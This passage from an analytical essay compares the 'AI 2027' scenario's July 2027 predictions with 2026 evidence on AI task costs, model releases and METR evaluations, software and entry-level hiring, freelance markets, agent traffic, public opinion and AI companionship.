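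None of these numbers shows that a company could do without the employee. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but considered it a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

### What a finished task costs

A model that is cheap to run can still be expensive to employ if most of its work is unusable. Dividing the Remote Labor Index's spending limit for a project by its automation rate gives a rough maximum for what a client could spend on AI per acceptable result.

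| Model | Limit per project | Automation rate | Most spent per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | about $950 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 |

The professionals charged $633 on average. The AI actually costs less than the table's last column shows, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects finish without reaching them. Clients could save most of the professional's fee if they knew in advance which projects the AI would complete successfully, but they may not save much if they try it on everything, pay for the failures and then check the results.

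Prices for a given level of ability are falling. Claude Opus 5 scores one point higher than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's main index and costs an average of $2.03 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. This saving of about a quarter is much smaller than the tenfold price difference between Agent-3-mini and Agent-3.

A tenfold difference in price per attempt can overstate the savings from a cheaper model, because cheaper models usually fail more often. In an invented example, a cheap model passes 65% of coding tasks, while an expensive one passes 85% but costs ten times as much per attempt. If each attempt with the cheap model costs $1, each success costs $1/0.65, or $1.54, with the cheap model and $10/0.85, or $11.76, with the expensive one. The expensive model therefore costs about 7.6 times as much per success.

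The advantage shrinks if a person has to redo every failure. If redoing a task costs *H*, the average cost per task is 1 + 0.35*H* with the cheap model and 10 + 0.15*H* with the expensive one. The cheap model saves money only if *H* is below 45, which is $9 if one attempt with it costs 20 cents. At the $50 an hour METR paid its volunteers, $9 buys about 11 minutes of a developer's time. The more expensive model would therefore cost less overall for most programming jobs.

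A company can do better by trying the cheap model first and sending only its failures to the expensive one, at an average cost of 1 + 0.35 × 10, or 4.5. The pair should succeed at least as often as the expensive model alone, for less than half the price. This works only where there is a cheap way to detect failures, such as an automatic test. Programmers often have such tests, but a client who orders an animated advertisement doesn't, and the trouble with the Remote Labor Index's automated judge suggests that AI can't yet do the checking instead.

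### Releases, AGI and outside testing

In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its two best generations of AI to itself and then surprises the public in July. In the nearest real case, the wait was much shorter. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, but by mid-June it was selling Fable 5, which LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* calls the first publicly available Mythos-class model. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the "safe" version of the more powerful Mythos 5.

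Like Agent-3-mini, Fable is the public counterpart of a more restricted model, but it isn't a budget version. It ranks above Anthropic's Opus line, and it needed the larger spending limit on the Remote Labor Index because its price per word is high.

The government has also been less accommodating than the one in the story, which protects OpenBrain from regulation. It temporarily restricted access to Fable 5. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 as well. It gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, but planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the next few days.

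The chapter's other public event is an announcement of AGI. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI makes the narrower claim that the model has effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently an AI learns to handle unfamiliar interactive environments. Despite the test's name, claiming human parity on it is not the same as claiming that the model can do most mental work.

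In the scenario, outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before its release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days, or two weeks, with access to the model's visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR also had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5. In both cases Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

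METR used this time mainly to assess how much the models could speed up AI research. In the scenario, evaluators find a serious biological risk by retraining the model, which requires deeper access than running it on test tasks.

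## Data on jobs, startups and public opinion

Some of the scenario's predictions about jobs are for late 2026, so readers can check those now. It predicts turmoil for junior software engineers by then, and very good pay for people who can manage and check the work of AI teams. It predicts that programmer hiring will nearly stop by July 2027.

### Programmer hiring

US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the twelve months to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) takes these figures from Live Data Technologies, a firm that tracks job changes, and reports that hiring has fallen every year since the peak. Companies were still hiring more than 9,000 engineers a month. If the fall continued at its average rate of roughly 20% a year, they would be hiring about 78,000 a year in July 2027, a third of the peak. Hiring would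 have to fall much faster to have "nearly stopped" by then, as AI 2027 forecasts.

Some of the slump may have little to do with demand. A count of job changes includes engineers who move between employers, so it also falls when more of them stay in their jobs.

Advertised programming jobs in the United States became more common in the year after *AI 2027* came out in spring 2025. *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, an index in the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED database, stood at 72 on 1 May 2026, where 100 is the level of February 2020. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reported a rise of 14% over the previous year, which puts the index at about 63 in spring 2025. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, programming job postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level in June 2026, although job postings overall had returned to about their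 pre-pandemic level.

The recovery may have ended since then. Rachitsky also used data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Open engineering roles grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March. Openings for technology recruiters, however, have nearly quadrupled since mid-2023. Rachitsky thinks this could be an early sign that engineering hiring will pick up, since companies need recruiters before they can hire anyone else.

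### Young workers

The scenario expects beginners to suffer first, but none of these figures separates them from experienced engineers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked at beginners across all occupations, using records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which depends on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do much faster.

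Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. This 19% gap is the study's headline figure, up from 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

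Firms reached this point mainly by hiring fewer young people, while departures changed little. This resembles the July chapter, where hiring nearly stops without mass dismissals, but on a much smaller scale. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves the age group within four years, so if firms had stopped hiring, birthdays alone would have cut the number of these workers by about a quarter each year. The number fell by only 11% in three and a half years, so firms still replaced most of the people who left.

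Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6% over the same period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not displaced workers on a wide scale.

They also call their results descriptive and warn against reading them as the effect of AI. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

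Interest rates are another possible explanation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve changed its policy but before ChatGPT existed. Remote work may also have contributed, because it makes beginners harder to train. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such factors, the decline among entry-level workers only became notable in 2024. SIEPR considers a direct effect of AI more plausible from then on, because the models were much better and more firms used them.

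The best evidence that AI is involved is that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but was flat or rising where they mostly use AI to support their own work. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that gap, and it has kept widening long after rates peaked.

### AI agents and job postings

For much of that period, most people used AI as a chatbot, whereas Agent-3-mini works by itself. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tried to isolate the effect of agents. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to more than 400 AI models. They counted the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in responses that end with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or query a database.

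Borri and colleagues then estimated each company's exposure from its share price. A company counts as more exposed if its shares do better, relative to the market, in weeks when agent use grows quickly. They matched 1,784 listed US companies with 34.8 million job postings and checked whether exposure predicted how many jobs a company later advertised.

Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of companies, if exposure follows a bell curve) had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. The effect was larger after Anthropic released the much more capable Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. Companies one standard deviation more exposed just before that release had 4.73% lower growth in the six months after it. Growth was 4.54% lower for non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant change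 for senior ones. Advertised wages did not fall.

Share prices are only an indirect sign of which companies use agents, so Borri and colleagues checked the exposure measure against company filings. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure added 1.39 percentage points to the chance that a company would mention AI agents in the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. The measure therefore has some validity, though most of the exposed companies didn't mention agents. The estimated effect was largest in health care, at 7.50%, which is surprising if coding agents are the main cause.

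The test around Claude Code 2.0 assumes that, without the release, companies with more and less exposure would have advertised jobs at similar rates. Nobody can verify this, although their similar rates before the release support it. Anything else that affected the more exposed companies in autumn 2025 would look like an effect of agents.

These estimates also compare companies with one another, so they don't show what happened to the total number of postings. Exposed companies could advertise 2% fewer jobs than others while the number of jobs in the economy rises. Even a company two standard deviations above average in exposure would have only about 4% lower growth in postings on the main estimate, or 9% on the estimate for the months after Claude Code 2.0, which is far from a hiring stop.

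Job postings are a weaker measure of hiring than payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that generative AI led employers to advertise more jobs they were less intent on filling. This could help explain why, in Rachitsky's data, engineering openings rose 44% from January 2024 while hiring fell 17%. Rachitsky attributes the gap to good engineers becoming harder to recruit. Under either explanation, hires are a better guide to the July forecast than openings.

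### Freelancers

Freelancers should feel competition from an AI remote worker sooner than employees do, because a client can switch to AI between contracts without dismissing anyone. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracks 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. The Upwork marketplace also supplied most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

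A freelancer's exposure is the share of tasks in their line of work that could be done at least twice as fast with a language model, without loss of quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80, the highest in the sample. Siddiq and Zhang found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts in the most exposed categories fell about 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. The drop was 9.6% in the last year of data, so the effect is growing.

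These percentages apply to freelancers with the highest exposure. The average freelancer's exposure is 0.25, a little under a third of the maximum, so the same model implies a relative fall of only about 2.3% for them, or 3.1% in the last year.

Siddiq and Zhang focused more on which freelancers clients choose. They built a statistical model that predicts each freelancer's contracts from their profile and hourly rate, then calculated how much each part of the profile contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed categories, the contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by a combined 7.8%. Some of that fall follows from the drop in demand, because the contributions have to add up to a smaller total. But the contribution of price rose by 1.1%, and clients shifted towards cheaper freelancers. If AI helps weaker workers produce better work, clients have less reason to pay extra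 for an expert.

The threat in the July chapter is an AI that can do a job from start to finish. Long before any AI can do that with a commission, a translator can lose income to a cheaper translator who uses AI.

The study probably understates the damage. It includes only people who had a contract in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026, so it leaves out anyone who gave up and closed their account. It also ends before the models that scored highest on the Remote Labor Index came out.

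Upwork cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, or about 4.5% at the midpoint, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Management said the new forecast assumes faster automation by AI and no improvement in the labour market. Upwork was also getting fewer visitors from Google after changes to search, so AI's effect on freelance work accounts for only part of the cut.

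### New apps and integration consultants

OpenRouter's traffic gives an indirect view of the scenario's flood of new apps, because firms that build on someone else's model have to buy tokens. Borri and colleagues report that the service handled 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 and 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026, about 23 times as many. Agents' share rose from 8.5% to 76.8%.

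This overstates the growth in the number of jobs people give to AI, since agents use far more text per request. In a sample from 2026, a typical coding request used about 61,000 tokens and an agent request 48,000, compared with fewer than 9,500 for other requests. Even if the growth is divided by six to allow for this, traffic almost quadrupled in a year. Some of that traffic may have moved from other services, as OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens. Traffic also doesn't measure investment in wrapper startups, which is the other half of the prediction.

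Businesses seem to want help integrating AI. Stiles writes in *Upwork*, an article about the marketplace's annual skills report, that the number of clients hiring freelancers for AI-related work grew 109% in 2025, led by video and integration. The figures come from Upwork itself, which has an interest in advertising a boom. They also measure growth from an unstated base, which could be small.

Established consulting firms have fared worse than the July chapter suggests. According to the news aggregator Financial Radars' *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety*, investors sold shares in consulting and software firms because they feared AI would automate the firms' work. Anthropic has since signed deals with some of them, which helped lift some technology shares. Anthropic and OpenAI are also pitching "AI transformation" directly to private-equity firms that own vulnerable businesses,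 so consultants who install AI for clients may have to compete with the companies that make it.

### Public opinion

Americans have become more hostile to AI, as the scenario predicted. Financial Radars reports a Quinnipiac survey from March 2026 in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. At most 45% expected more good than harm, so the net balance was −10% or lower. In an NBC News poll, AI had a lower net favourability than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations.

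The scenario's −35% is OpenBrain's rating, but these questions are about AI in general. The two can differ a lot, since someone may worry about AI but like the company whose chatbot they use every day, or find AI useful but distrust the people who run the industry. A fair comparison needs a poll about OpenAI, Anthropic or whichever company is ahead in July 2027.

The fear behind the scenario's figure is better supported by evidence. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expect it to increase them, a balance of −59 percentage points. Experts are much less pessimistic, with 39% expecting fewer jobs and 19% expecting more. In the scenario, the public goes further than expecting job losses and sees AI as a plot by technology companies.

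### AI as a close friend

The prediction that 10% of Americans will consider an AI "a close friend" may be nearly true already, depending on how strictly "close" is defined. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of adult internet users in the US had used AI for social or emotional purposes in the previous six months. This is a broad category that includes people who chat with AI only to amuse themselves.

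The researchers then surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 such users (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). Thirty-one per cent considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that. Since these users make up 27% of adult internet users, about 8.4% of adult internet users, or one in twelve, regard an AI as a friend. Including those who chose "more complicated" raises the share to 12.4%.

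Several answers in the survey give an idea of how strong the attachment is, although it had no question about close friends. The last column shows each result multiplied by 27%.

| Answer | Share of those who use AI socially | Share of adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 36% | 9.7% |
| Consider their chatbot a friend | 31% | 8.4% |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot | 24% | 6.5% |
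| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 11% | 3.0% |

A stricter question would probably give a figure between 3% and 8%. The true share of all adults is slightly lower still, because the survey left out people who don't use the internet.

AI 2027 also predicts that these friendships will be mostly among the young. Younger adults do use AI socially more than older adults, but the rate is slightly higher among people aged 30 to 49 (38%) than among those aged 18 to 29 (36%). Among those over 65, it is 14%.
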